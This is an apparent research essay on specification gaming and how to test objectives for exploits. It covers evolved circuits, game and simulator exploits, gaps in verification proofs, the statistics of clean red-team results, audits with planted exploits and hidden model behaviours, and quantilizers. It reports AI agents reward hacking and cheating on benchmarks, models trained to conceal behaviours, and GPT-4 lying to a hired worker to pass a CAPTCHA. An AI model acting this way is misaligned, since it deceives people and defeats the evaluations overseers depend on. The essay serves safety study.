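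Engineers normally treat such a chip as a set of logic functions joined by wires. In that model, a cell whose output goes nowhere can't affect anything. The model covered every possible string of 1,800 bits, but it was wrong about what some of them did.

Thompson's circuit did the job he wanted, so it was not an exploit, but it did depend on the conditions in which the program had tested it. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range of temperatures from the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows, the output wavered. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the search needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. He did not try it on a second chip.

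*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search that did produce an exploit. The aim was a ten-transistor circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal without the capacitors that usually set the timing. Such a circuit is very unlikely to arise by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

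*AI Finds A Way* retells this as a settled discovery and says the circuit's score was nearly perfect. Bird and Layzell wrote more cautiously that the scores were high and that it "seems" that some circuits had amplified radio signals. Their evidence is that many of the faulty circuits reacted when someone put a hand near them, as a circuit with a very sensitive input would.

The exploit needed both radio signals from computers in the room and a score that rewarded noise. Someone testing a simulation of the circuit board could have noticed the problem with the score, but would have found no radio signals to amplify. Other circuits in these experiments relied on the oscilloscope that measured them, or stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

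### Simulators and games

When the environment is a program, its code determines which actions work. The exploits are actions that the code allows but that the designers' understanding of the program doesn't include.

*AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which two teams of AI agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The play area at first had no edges, so the hiders picked up a section of wall and ran away behind it forever, until the researchers fenced in the area. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator lets agents push themselves along whether or not they are on the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it.

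A person listing strategies for hide-and-seek would have assumed that walls are solid and that nobody can ride a box by pushing on themselves. Someone who searched the simulator could have found exploits that break both assumptions, as the agents did. Whether an exploit falls outside the tester's model depends on both the exploit and the model.

In the computer game NetHack, by contrast, an exploit was available to every agent, but weaker ones missed it. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle several levels down in a dungeon. It succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier agent had done, but it never left the first level. Instead, it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the success check accepted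 it. Earlier algorithms had played in the same environment without finding this trick. Klissarov and colleagues speculate that their agent found rarer features of the game because it explored more deeply. More or better search could have been enough for the earlier algorithms to find the exploit too.

*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 such accounts, 16 of which researchers supplied for the collection. The editors picked them because they were surprising, so they are good evidence of what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

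### Proofs stop at the edge of the model

A mathematical proof covers every case in its model, including those no search would reach, but not cases outside the model, where researchers have found serious faults.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. The developers of each system had written computer-checked proofs that its main program worked correctly. Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk, three were in the tools that check the proofs, and two were in the specifications, which state what the developers set out to prove. The table gives examples.

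| System | What the developers relied on | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | It returns part of the request, and the server crashes |
| Verdi | Every entry in the log on disk is complete | A crash during writing leaves part of an entry, and the server can't restart |
| Verdi | The program has enough memory for its function calls | It runs out when another server has fallen more than 500,000 requests behind |
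| Chapar | The network delivers each update exactly once | Updates go missing or arrive twice, and users see outdated data |
| IronFleet | The specification covers what users expect | It allows a server to carry out a repeated request twice |

The memory fault is the most like Thompson's circuit. The code that crashed came from the proven part of Verdi, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would use.

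IronFleet's developers disputed that their specification had a bug. IronFleet prevented duplicate requests from taking effect twice, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification omitted this protection and did not consider it part of the property they had proved. Whichever side is right about the definition, users could not rely on the proof to guarantee this protection.

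These results also show how much the proofs achieved. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers stay in agreement, and found none, while mature systems without proofs had many. The study covered only three research prototypes, so the split of mistakes between proven and unproven parts is rough evidence, but the contrast is large.

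Wi-Fi security failed in a similar way. In the WPA2 standard, a device and a network first exchange messages to agree on a key (the handshake), then use the key to encrypt data. Researchers had separately proved the handshake and the encryption secure. In 2017, other researchers published KRACK, an attack on WPA2 that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post, discusses why the proofs did not rule out the attack.

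Both proofs were correct, but nobody had checked that the handshake met a condition the encryption needed. The encryption is secure only if a device never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. The handshake proof did not cover when a device installs the key, so it did not rule out a device reinstalling the same key and restarting the counter.

### Enlarging the model

Testers can add whatever their model was missing. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) models the handshake together with the encryption and other features such as a sleep mode. This was the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to detect KRACK, and it supports an argument that the repaired protocol is secure. But it came three years after the attack, when researchers already knew which interaction mattered.

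Testers can look for gaps beforehand by breaking something on purpose. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of a program and checks whether verification then fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification probably leaves something out. The hospital could do the same in a test copy by changing a recorded time and seeing whether its checks detect the change. This method finds only the gaps that involve something a tester thinks to break.

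Enlarging the model also makes it harder to search. If each step of a 20-step plan offers 12 actions instead of 10, there are about 38 times as many possible plans.

A model may never fully capture a physical environment. Thompson says that to design his circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Bird and Layzell report that simulated circuits did not oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance that researchers expected in the working circuits. They argue that anyone who writes a simulation has to decide in advance which interactions are possible. Software is easier to model, since an IT department can at least list an account's permissions.

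A model can also contain effects that the real environment lacks. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or put out their fireballs as they formed, but these don't work in the real game. A tester who searched such a model could report exploits that don't exist in the real environment and spend time fixing them.

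### Shrinking the real environment

Designers can instead restrict the system until a simple description of it is true. Thompson explains that chip designers avoid many possible ways of connecting components because the chip would otherwise stop behaving like digital logic. IronFleet's developers limited the size of its data so they could prove that every message would fit into a single network packet. Two of Verdi's bugs arose because its messages could grow too large. IronFleet also had the fewest unproven components of the three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the code that connects it to the network.

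An assumption may hold only under a particular restriction. Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk in as many different ways as possible. They assumed that it could not move forward without its feet touching the ground, which was reasonable because the standard version of the task ends an attempt when the robot falls. When they removed that rule, the robot fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground.

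The most useful restriction for the hospital is to take all times from a device that the scheduling system can't write to. This is a stronger fix than adding the clock to the tester's model, because nobody has to list all the ways of altering the records.

However, the assumption that the system can't write to the device is also part of the managers' model, and it could be wrong. The hide-and-seek researchers wrongly believed that their walls were solid. The system might also get a person to do what it can't do itself, for example by asking a receptionist to use the device late. In a safety evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model told a hired worker that it was visually impaired so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. *AI Finds A Way* points out that the researchers had suggested hiring someone and passed the messages on, but the model came up with the lie itself.

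Restrictions also limit what a system can usefully do. Bird and Layzell note that constraining the search makes the resulting circuits easier to understand but loses the benefits of unconventional designs. A scheduling system that can't write to the records at all can't register patients, so the hospital would have to pay a clerk to do it.

### Testing in the real environment

Thompson and Layzell could score their circuits without a complete model of them, because they ran each one. Anything in the room that affected a circuit could affect its score, whether or not they knew about it.

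But the results hold only for the test conditions. Some circuits depended on a particular temperature, oscilloscope or soldering iron. Thompson planned to run each new circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favour designs that worked on all of them. He warned that this might not work because he could not try every combination.

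Real-world tests also do harm when they go wrong. A hospital can't let a tester register patients late to learn whether it raises the score. In 2026, AI agents under test acted on real systems that their testers had believed were out of reach. Shao and colleagues point out that each step towards more realistic test environments has also given agents new ways to get around the test.

The hospital could test on a copy of its records software, with invented patients. The copy would accept the same commands as the real software, but it would have no receptionists and no connection to the rest of the hospital, so it would be another model of the environment. Fonseca and colleagues took a middle course, running the real programs while another program imitated lost, duplicated and reordered messages and failed disk writes. Together with their other tests, this caught 13 of the 16 bugs. The figure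 is optimistic because they built the tests after finding the bugs.

A weak searcher can still miss exploits when it tests in the real environment. The hallucination trick was always possible in NetHack, but nobody knew about it until a better agent found it.

### Investigating successes that nobody can explain

Someone discovered the circuits that picked up radio signals by looking at their output after they had scored well. Samvelyan and colleagues also found an exploit by watching agents they were training to fight battles in StarCraft II. The agents' scores were rising, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took control of the units and fought well enough to win.

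Unlike enlarging the model, this remedy does not require anyone to guess the exploit in advance. Investigators need only a high score and a record of how the system got it. Shao and colleagues examined records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. To measure how much a shortcut inflated a score, they subtracted the score the agent would get on the same task without it. For the hospital, altering the clock instead of reordering the queue would inflate the score by 120 − 75 = 45. In the comparisons they could make, shortcuts added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score. Their method can establish only what the saved records show, so an investigator would find no evidence of the altered clock if the hospital kept no log of changes to it.

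Investigators also need a reason to look. A score of 120 is impossible with an accurate clock, so it should alert the managers at once. If the system changed the clock just enough to score 85, the managers would probably attribute the score to a good schedule. They would have some chance of catching this if they checked a random sample of ordinary results as well as the strange ones.

The remedy also comes late, because some optimizer has to use the exploit before anyone can investigate it. No patient suffers if the surrogate finds it during testing, but if only the target optimizer can find it, the managers learn about it after the system is in use. They would therefore be wise to begin with a small, reversible trial.

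A careful investigation may not produce an explanation. Thompson never identified how the disconnected cells affected the rest of his circuit, and Bird and Layzell found it difficult to work out exactly how the successful oscillators worked. The managers would then have to decide whether to use something without knowing why it works. Refusing would protect them from some exploits, but it would also rule out working designs like Thompson's circuit.

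## What a clean test result is worth

Suppose the hospital's testers report that they found no exploit in the waiting-time score. How much this should reassure the managers depends on how likely they thought an exploit was beforehand and how likely the testers were to find one if it existed. If the managers can estimate both probabilities, they can calculate how likely it is that an exploit exists despite the clean result.

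### From a clean result to a probability

The *odds* that an exploit exists are the probability that one exists divided by the probability that none does. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. Evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which for a clean result is

P(clean result, if an exploit exists) / P(clean result, if none exists).

A ratio of 1 means a clean result was equally likely either way, so it is worth nothing. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more reassuring the result.

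The value of a clean result depends on the probability of getting one if an exploit exists, divided by the probability of getting one if none exists. If the managers check every report, a clean result is certain when no exploit exists, so the denominator is 1. If the testers would find an existing exploit with probability *d*, the numerator is 1 − *d*. Suppose the managers start at even odds that an exploit exists. If the testers would find it 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.1, and a clean result lowers the probability of an exploit from 50% to 0.1/1.1, or 9%. The same result from testers who would find it only 10% of the time lowers the probability to 0.9/1.9, or 47%.

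| Probability of an exploit before the test | After a clean result, if *d* = 10% | If *d* = 50% | If *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

Assuming at the outset a 50% chance that an objective can be exploited is not too pessimistic, since Zeng and colleagues found exploits in about half of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### What hundreds of clean trials establish

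If a test consists of *n* independent trials, each with probability *p* of exposing a problem, all of them come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean trials we can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a clerk follows up 300 randomly chosen patients and finds that the front desk registered every one of them on arrival, the managers can be 95% confident that late registration affects fewer than one patient in 100.

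Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what such results are worth in safety tests of language models. The widely used AdvBench test contains 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, its rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.57%, or about one in 174. But the rates that matter may be much lower. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer either once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000, and both rates are equally likely before the test. Refusing all 520 requests gives a likelihood ratio of (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, which lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

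For more frequent problems, 520 requests are more than enough. Kaur calculates the chance of *false certification*, in which a model that gives harmful answers at a given rate gives none during the test. At a rate of 1%, 299 requests keep this chance below 5%. At a rate of 0.1%, a model would pass all 520 AdvBench requests 59% of the time. The table shows how many independent trials a clean result needs. The rows about odds compare the given rate with half that rate.

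| Purpose of the test | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The *evidential ceiling* is Kaur's term for the largest factor by which one result can change the odds on a fixed budget. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Rescoring or summarizing the same results can't raise the ceiling.

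The principle that a single exploit refutes an objective is about whether an exploit exists, not how common it is. Another of Kaur's results seems to conflict with this principle, but it compares two rates. When the question is whether the rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%, finding none in 520 requests is 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. Both findings favour the lower rate, because the two rates predict about five and about three harmful answers.

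### What counts as a trial

These figures assume the trials are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many requests from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests count as about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a limit of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%, though Kaur warns that the correction is approximate.

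When testers base each attempt on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A nurse who tries 100 schedules this way in an afternoon has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start over without any shared notes.

The rule of three also applies only to options drawn the way the test drew them. Kaur points out that a harm may occur only in cases that a test almost never samples but that come up constantly in use. A clean result then sets no limit on the harm in use. An optimizer tends to create this situation because it seeks out high scores. The clerk's 300 patients are good evidence of how the front desk works now, but they tell us little about what a system rewarded for shorter recorded waits would do.

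### Testers who object to everything

Kaur's main lesson is that a clean result is informative only if the testers' method succeeds much more often against bad systems than against good ones. If it succeeds with probability *q*₁ against a bad system and *q*₀ against a good one, the likelihood ratio of *n* independent failures is

[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

With *q*₁ = 90% and *q*₀ = 10%, a single failed attack cuts the odds to a ninth. With *q*₁ = 90% and *q*₀ = 85%, it cuts them only to two thirds, and five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. If both rates are 90%, a failed attack leaves the odds unchanged. Researchers usually report only how often their attacks succeed, which does not distinguish these cases.

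Suppose a nurse objects to 90% of bad scoring rules but also to 85% of sound ones. The managers can check each objection and dismiss the false alarms, but this does not make her silence more informative. If she raises false alarms at the same 85% rate whatever the rule, she needs to find real exploits in only a third of bad rules to object to 90% of them. Her true *d* is therefore a third, and 1 − *d* is two thirds, the same as the ratio of her silence rates (10% on bad rules to 15% on sound ones).

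### Why repetition stops helping

By Kaur's formula, five failed campaigns with success rates of 90% and 10% cut the odds by a factor of about 59,000. The formula assumes that earlier failures don't change a campaign's chance of finding the exploit. But if the exploit is beyond the surrogate's reach, every campaign will miss it, no matter how many nurses try.

Suppose the managers initially think there is a 50% chance that an exploit exists. If one does, there is a 50% chance that the surrogate cannot find it, and otherwise each run has a 50% chance of finding it. The probability that *n* runs all miss an existing exploit is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ. For one run this is 0.75, so after one clean run the probability that an exploit exists falls to 0.75/1.75, or 43%. The last column shows the results of mistakenly treating each run as an independent 25% chance of finding the exploit.

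| Clean runs | Probability that an exploit exists | Mistaken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 34% | 19% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.3% |

No number of clean runs by the nurse can bring the probability of an exploit below 33%. In general, the odds can't fall below the starting odds multiplied by the chance that the tester can't find an existing exploit. Lowering that minimum requires a different tester. If a database administrator could eventually find half of the exploits that the nurse can't, the minimum would drop from 33% to 20%.

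The floor can also rule out using the system. Kaur shows that using it is worthwhile only if the odds of a problem are no higher than the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from a missed problem. In this example, the odds never fall below one half. If the hospital would lose more than twice as much from a missed exploit as from a needless delay, no number of clean runs from this surrogate would justify switching the system on.

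Repeated software tests have missed flaws in this way. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that most browsers and streaming services use to handle video. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without anyone noticing it. If those runs had been independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one in 1.7 million on the chance that any one run would expose the flaw. That bound may well have been correct for those tools, but the flaw was still there, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview eventually supplied a fix.

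In another case, more runs did help. Anthropic says that the same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. PC Gamer quotes the company explaining that the search took a thousand runs and that nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. If one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, 50 clean runs lower a 50% probability that it exists to only 49%, but 3,000 lower it to 5%. Until someone finds the flaw, clean runs alone don't show whether testers could find it with more runs or couldn't find it at all.

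### Estimating what is left from what turned up

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest to *fuzzers*, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The simplest estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of behaviour is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. If 10,000 simulated schedules produce 20 kinds of behaviour that each appear once, the next schedule has about a 0.2% chance of producing a new kind. Böhme tested such estimates on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate. But they cover only what that fuzzer can generate, so they could help the hospital decide when to stop a search but wouldn't show whether a different tester would find more.

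Ecologists also compare two samples. If one tester finds 20 exploits and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) objects that this does not work for fuzzing, because the two searches are not independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. Testers with similar habits will find many of the same exploits, which makes the estimate too low. If the two testers had 14 exploits in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be about 21, the same number they had found, and the search would look complete.

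### Planting exploits to measure a tester

Designers can estimate what share of exploits a surrogate catches by planting some and counting how many it finds. The IT department could hide five exploits in a copy of the records software and give the nurse an afternoon to look for them. Kaur thinks this kind of check is necessary to interpret a clean result, and says that almost no laboratory reports this rate.

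*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants exploits in text games and detects each use with software. Some games had a hidden file containing the answer, and others had a bug in code the player could read. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden file but exploited the bug in 28% of trials, while Grok 4.1 Fast opened the file in 56% and exploited the bug in 32%. A detection rate averaged over different kinds of exploit would therefore be a poor guide to any one kind. The rates reflect willingness as well as ability, since models cheated less when told not to. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to command-line tasks.

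*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. These are faults in models rather than objectives, but the calculation is the same. The investigator's average success rate depended on how the researchers had trained the models, ranging from 51% on the easiest type to 22% on the hardest. A clean result would therefore lower a 50% chance of a hidden behaviour to 33% for the easiest type and 44% for the hardest.

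The investigator's tools mattered even more. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigator identified in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with a tool that let it write the start of the model's replies. A single clean run would lower a 50% estimated chance of the bias to 48% with ordinary chat and to 6% with the tool. These estimates assume no false alarms, which the study does not measure because every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator always had to make ten guesses.

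Planted faults can make a tester look better or worse than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour trained narrowly into a model may be easier to find than one that develops on its own, so a tester that does well on planted cases may do worse on natural ones. But some planted behaviours may barely exist. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether 13 AuditBench models showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. Only seven did, so a tester that found nothing in the other six may have had little to find.

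Designers can plant only the exploits that someone has thought of, and they can't correct for this more basic limit. The nurse's results would show how many of the IT department's planted exploits she can find. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that a measured attack success rate applies to particular attacks, conditions and judges. The exercise leaves out exploits that nobody at the hospital can imagine, and those exploits keep the floor high.

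### Exploits that newer models find later

To estimate how many exploits lie beyond a surrogate's reach, designers can have a newer model attack objectives that the surrogate has already tested. In Zeng and colleagues' repair experiment, before any repairs, Opus 5 could cheat at least once on 48 of the 102 tasks, even though the checkers ran in separate containers and it couldn't see their code. After five rounds of repair by the weaker model, Luna, it could cheat on 20 tasks, and after fifteen rounds, on 18. This levelling off resembles the floor in the calculation, although each round also changed the checkers.

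The final number was about four times as high when Opus 5 could read the code, so the estimate depends heavily on what the target optimizer will be able to see. Not all the final checkers were clean, because the process also stops when its budget runs out. Luna may have found some of the remaining exploits but failed to repair them. To estimate the floor, the researchers would have to count only the checkers where Luna's last search found nothing.

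Such an estimate is likely to be too low, since the newer model will also miss exploits and the judges may not recognize everything it finds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* detects cheating with fixed rules and warns that these may not catch new strategies from future models. News reports have the opposite bias. They cover a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years but not the programs in which a newer model found nothing, so they can't show what share of old clean results were wrong.

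Benchmark maintainers could measure how often one generation of testers misses exploits that the next one finds. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, describes an audit in which AI agents try to cheat on each task before release. The maintainers patched 12 exploits this way and repeat the audit as the agents' tools improve. They could estimate the miss rate by also recording how many previously clean tasks fail each new audit. Using that rate for a much stronger target optimizer would still mean assuming that the gap between the testers and the target is no larger than the gap between successive generations of testers.

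## Guarantees that hold for any optimizer

The estimates so far of what a tester has missed all depend on how much better the target optimizer searches. Some arguments avoid that comparison by covering all the options at once or by restricting how the system may choose among them. If their assumptions hold, their conclusions apply equally to a person and to a system that nobody has built yet.

### Proving that nothing scores higher

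Suppose the hospital can add *x* nurses and *y* doctors to the evening shift, and either can work part of a shift. Each nurse adds 3 points to the score and each doctor adds 2, because nurses clear minor cases quickly. The hospital has rooms for four extra staff, so *x* + *y* ≤ 4. A doctor costs as much as three nurses and the budget covers six nurses, so *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6. Only three nurses are free, so *x* ≤ 3.

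Three nurses and one doctor meet all these limits and score 11. To prove that no plan does better, double the first limit and add the third:

2(*x* + *y*) + *x* ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which simplifies to 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11.

The left side is the score, so no plan within the limits can score above 11, however capable the optimizer is. The weights 2, 0 and 1 on the three limits are a certificate of this bound, which the nurse can check in a minute.

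Other weights also give valid bounds. Tripling the first limit gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 12, and since *y* can't be negative, the score can't exceed 12. This is true but looser. Finding the weights that give the lowest bound is a problem of the same kind, called the *dual*. For a problem with any number of variables, the two are

maximize *c* · *x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b* and *x* ≥ 0,
minimize *b* · *w* subject to *A*ᵀ*w* ≥ *c* and *w* ≥ 0,

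where *w* lists the weights. Any allowed *w* gives an upper bound, because *c* · *x* ≤ (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *x* = *w* · (*Ax*) ≤ *w* · *b*. This is *weak duality*. *Strong duality* adds that if the first problem has a highest score, the lowest bound equals it. So there is always short evidence for both halves of the claim that 11 is the maximum: a plan that reaches it, and weights showing that nothing exceeds it. For objectives in general, nobody knows of short evidence for the second half.

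The managers don't have to trust whoever supplies the weights. They could even get them from the scheduling system, because they can check by arithmetic whether the weights prove the bound.

The method is much weaker for choices that can't be split. Suppose ten appointments all conflict with one another, so only one can take place. If each limit only rules out one pair happening together, the best bound provable with weights is five appointments, because half of each appointment would satisfy every limit. That bound is correct, but the true maximum is one.

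A wrong environment model does more damage. Suppose the system can also alter the clock, which adds 10 points. The proof about 3*x* + 2*y* is still correct, but the score now includes those extra points and can reach 21. The managers can still use the bound to detect the error, since any recorded score above 11 shows that their model is wrong, though a small enough change to the clock would not push the score past 11. A weak tester can help by trying unusual plans on a copy of the software and looking for a score above 11. She doesn't need to find the best exploit or understand how it works.

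### Keeping bad options below a good one

To show that the highest-scoring option is acceptable, the managers can bound the scores of the bad options separately, since an upper bound on all options' scores isn't enough. If every bad option scores at most *b*, and they know of an acceptable option that scores more than *b*, then a bad option can't score highest, because the acceptable one scores more.

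Suppose the managers would reject any plan without an extra doctor. These bad plans have *y* = 0 and score 3*x*, which is at most 9 because only three nurses are free. Three nurses and one doctor score 11, so no maximizer is bad. The managers don't need to know that 11 is the maximum, because any available plan that scores above 9 is enough to rule out a bad maximizer. Two and a half nurses and one doctor, for example, score 9.5. A weak tester can therefore contribute a good plan even if she could never find the best one.

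Like the maximizer check, this argument protects the hospital only from an optimizer that reaches the maximum. One that stops early might choose three nurses and no doctor, an unacceptable plan that scores 9, over two nurses and one doctor, an acceptable plan that scores 8. The managers can fix this by refusing to run any plan that scores 9 or less. Every plan that passes is then acceptable, however well the system searches. This rule also rejects some acceptable plans, including the one that scores 8.

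The margin depends on what counts as bad. If the managers would also reject a doctor who works half a shift or less, bad plans can score up to 10. If they insist on a full shift, a plan with a doctor for 99% of a shift is bad and scores 10.98, so a tiny error in the scores could give a bad plan the highest score.

With the original version's margin of 2 points, the good plan still scores more than 10 and the bad ones less than 10 if the model gets each plan's score wrong by less than 1 point. A missing action can cause a much larger error. A plan with no doctor and an altered clock scores 19, more than any honest plan.

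If the managers have no formula for what they would reject, they could count every option as bad unless they can show that it is acceptable, but this raises the bound on bad options' scores and may leave no margin. No argument of this kind can work for the original waiting-time score, because late registration scores 100 and the best acceptable option scores 75. Someone who tried to prove that every bad option scores less than 75 would fail at late registration, as long as their model included it, and would learn that the objective needs repair.

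### Drawing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) restricts the optimizer instead. A *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution, such as the schedules the hospital's clerks would choose, weighted by how often they would choose each. It ranks the schedules by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random using the original weights. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

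Keeping only the top 1% of the distribution makes each remaining option 100 times as likely as before. In general, keeping the top fraction *q* makes no option more than 1/*q* times as likely. If harm can't be negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If clerks choose a disastrous schedule once in a million times, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses one at most once in 10,000 times, even if every disastrous schedule is in the top 1%.

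| Fraction kept (*q*) | Upper bound on disaster, per choice | Over 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the clerks) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% (no guarantee) |

The guarantee holds for any ranker, even a very strong system or one that deliberately ranks harmful schedules first, as long as the ranker can't control the base distribution or the random draw. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

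Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy with this kind of guarantee. If designers know only the average harm of the base distribution, all the harm might come from a single option, so making any option 100 times as likely could multiply the expected harm by 100. To guarantee that expected harm stays within 100 times the average, a system must cap every option at 100 times its base probability. It then gets the highest expected score by raising the best-scoring options to the cap and dropping the rest.

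A related method, which is easier to run, draws *n* schedules from the clerks' distribution and uses the one with the highest score. The chance of a disaster is at most *n* times the base rate, because a disaster can happen only if at least one of the *n* schedules is disastrous. In Wahi's example, a system produces a bad output once in 200 attempts, so the bound is 4% for eight draws. For a thousand draws the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

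### Objections to quantilizers

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the base rate. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about three million independent choices without a disaster to be 95% confident that its clerks cause one in fewer than one in a million choices. With 30,000 records, it could show only that the rate is below one in 10,000. At *q* = 0.01, the bound would be 1% per choice, which gives no guarantee over a thousand choices. The clerks' weakness as optimizers is an advantage because their ordinary work supplies the base distribution, but someone still has to recognize any bad schedules in the records.

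*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. One possible source is a language model trained to imitate people, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online discussion, objects that this loses the formal guarantee about how bad actions can be relative to normal human ones. Asking such a model to imitate very capable agents also risks having it imitate misaligned ones.

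The guarantee also assumes that unmeasured effects are mostly harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it disappears if both unmeasured harms and unmeasured benefits can be arbitrarily large. Suppose half of the clerks' schedules do 1,000 points of unmeasured good and the other half do 1,000 points of unmeasured harm. The average unmeasured effect is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will choose only harmful schedules. When benefits have no limit but harms do, Carey finds that either copying people or maximizing the score has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

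The guarantee can also fail over a sequence of choices. Suppose an exploit, like the one that uses a short-stay unit, takes three steps that are harmless separately. If clerks take each step 1% of the time, independently, they complete the exploit one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% at every step might complete it every time. If it instead chose a complete plan from the top 1% of plans, the chance would be at most one in 10,000, but the hospital would need a distribution over complete plans. MIRI's announcement reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

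Finally, designers have to accept weaker results. A quantilizer never chooses a schedule that the clerks would never choose, however good it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans, and cites an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which training with this kind of limit, combined with approval feedback, avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents. The experiment is encouraging evidence, but it doesn't establish a bound.

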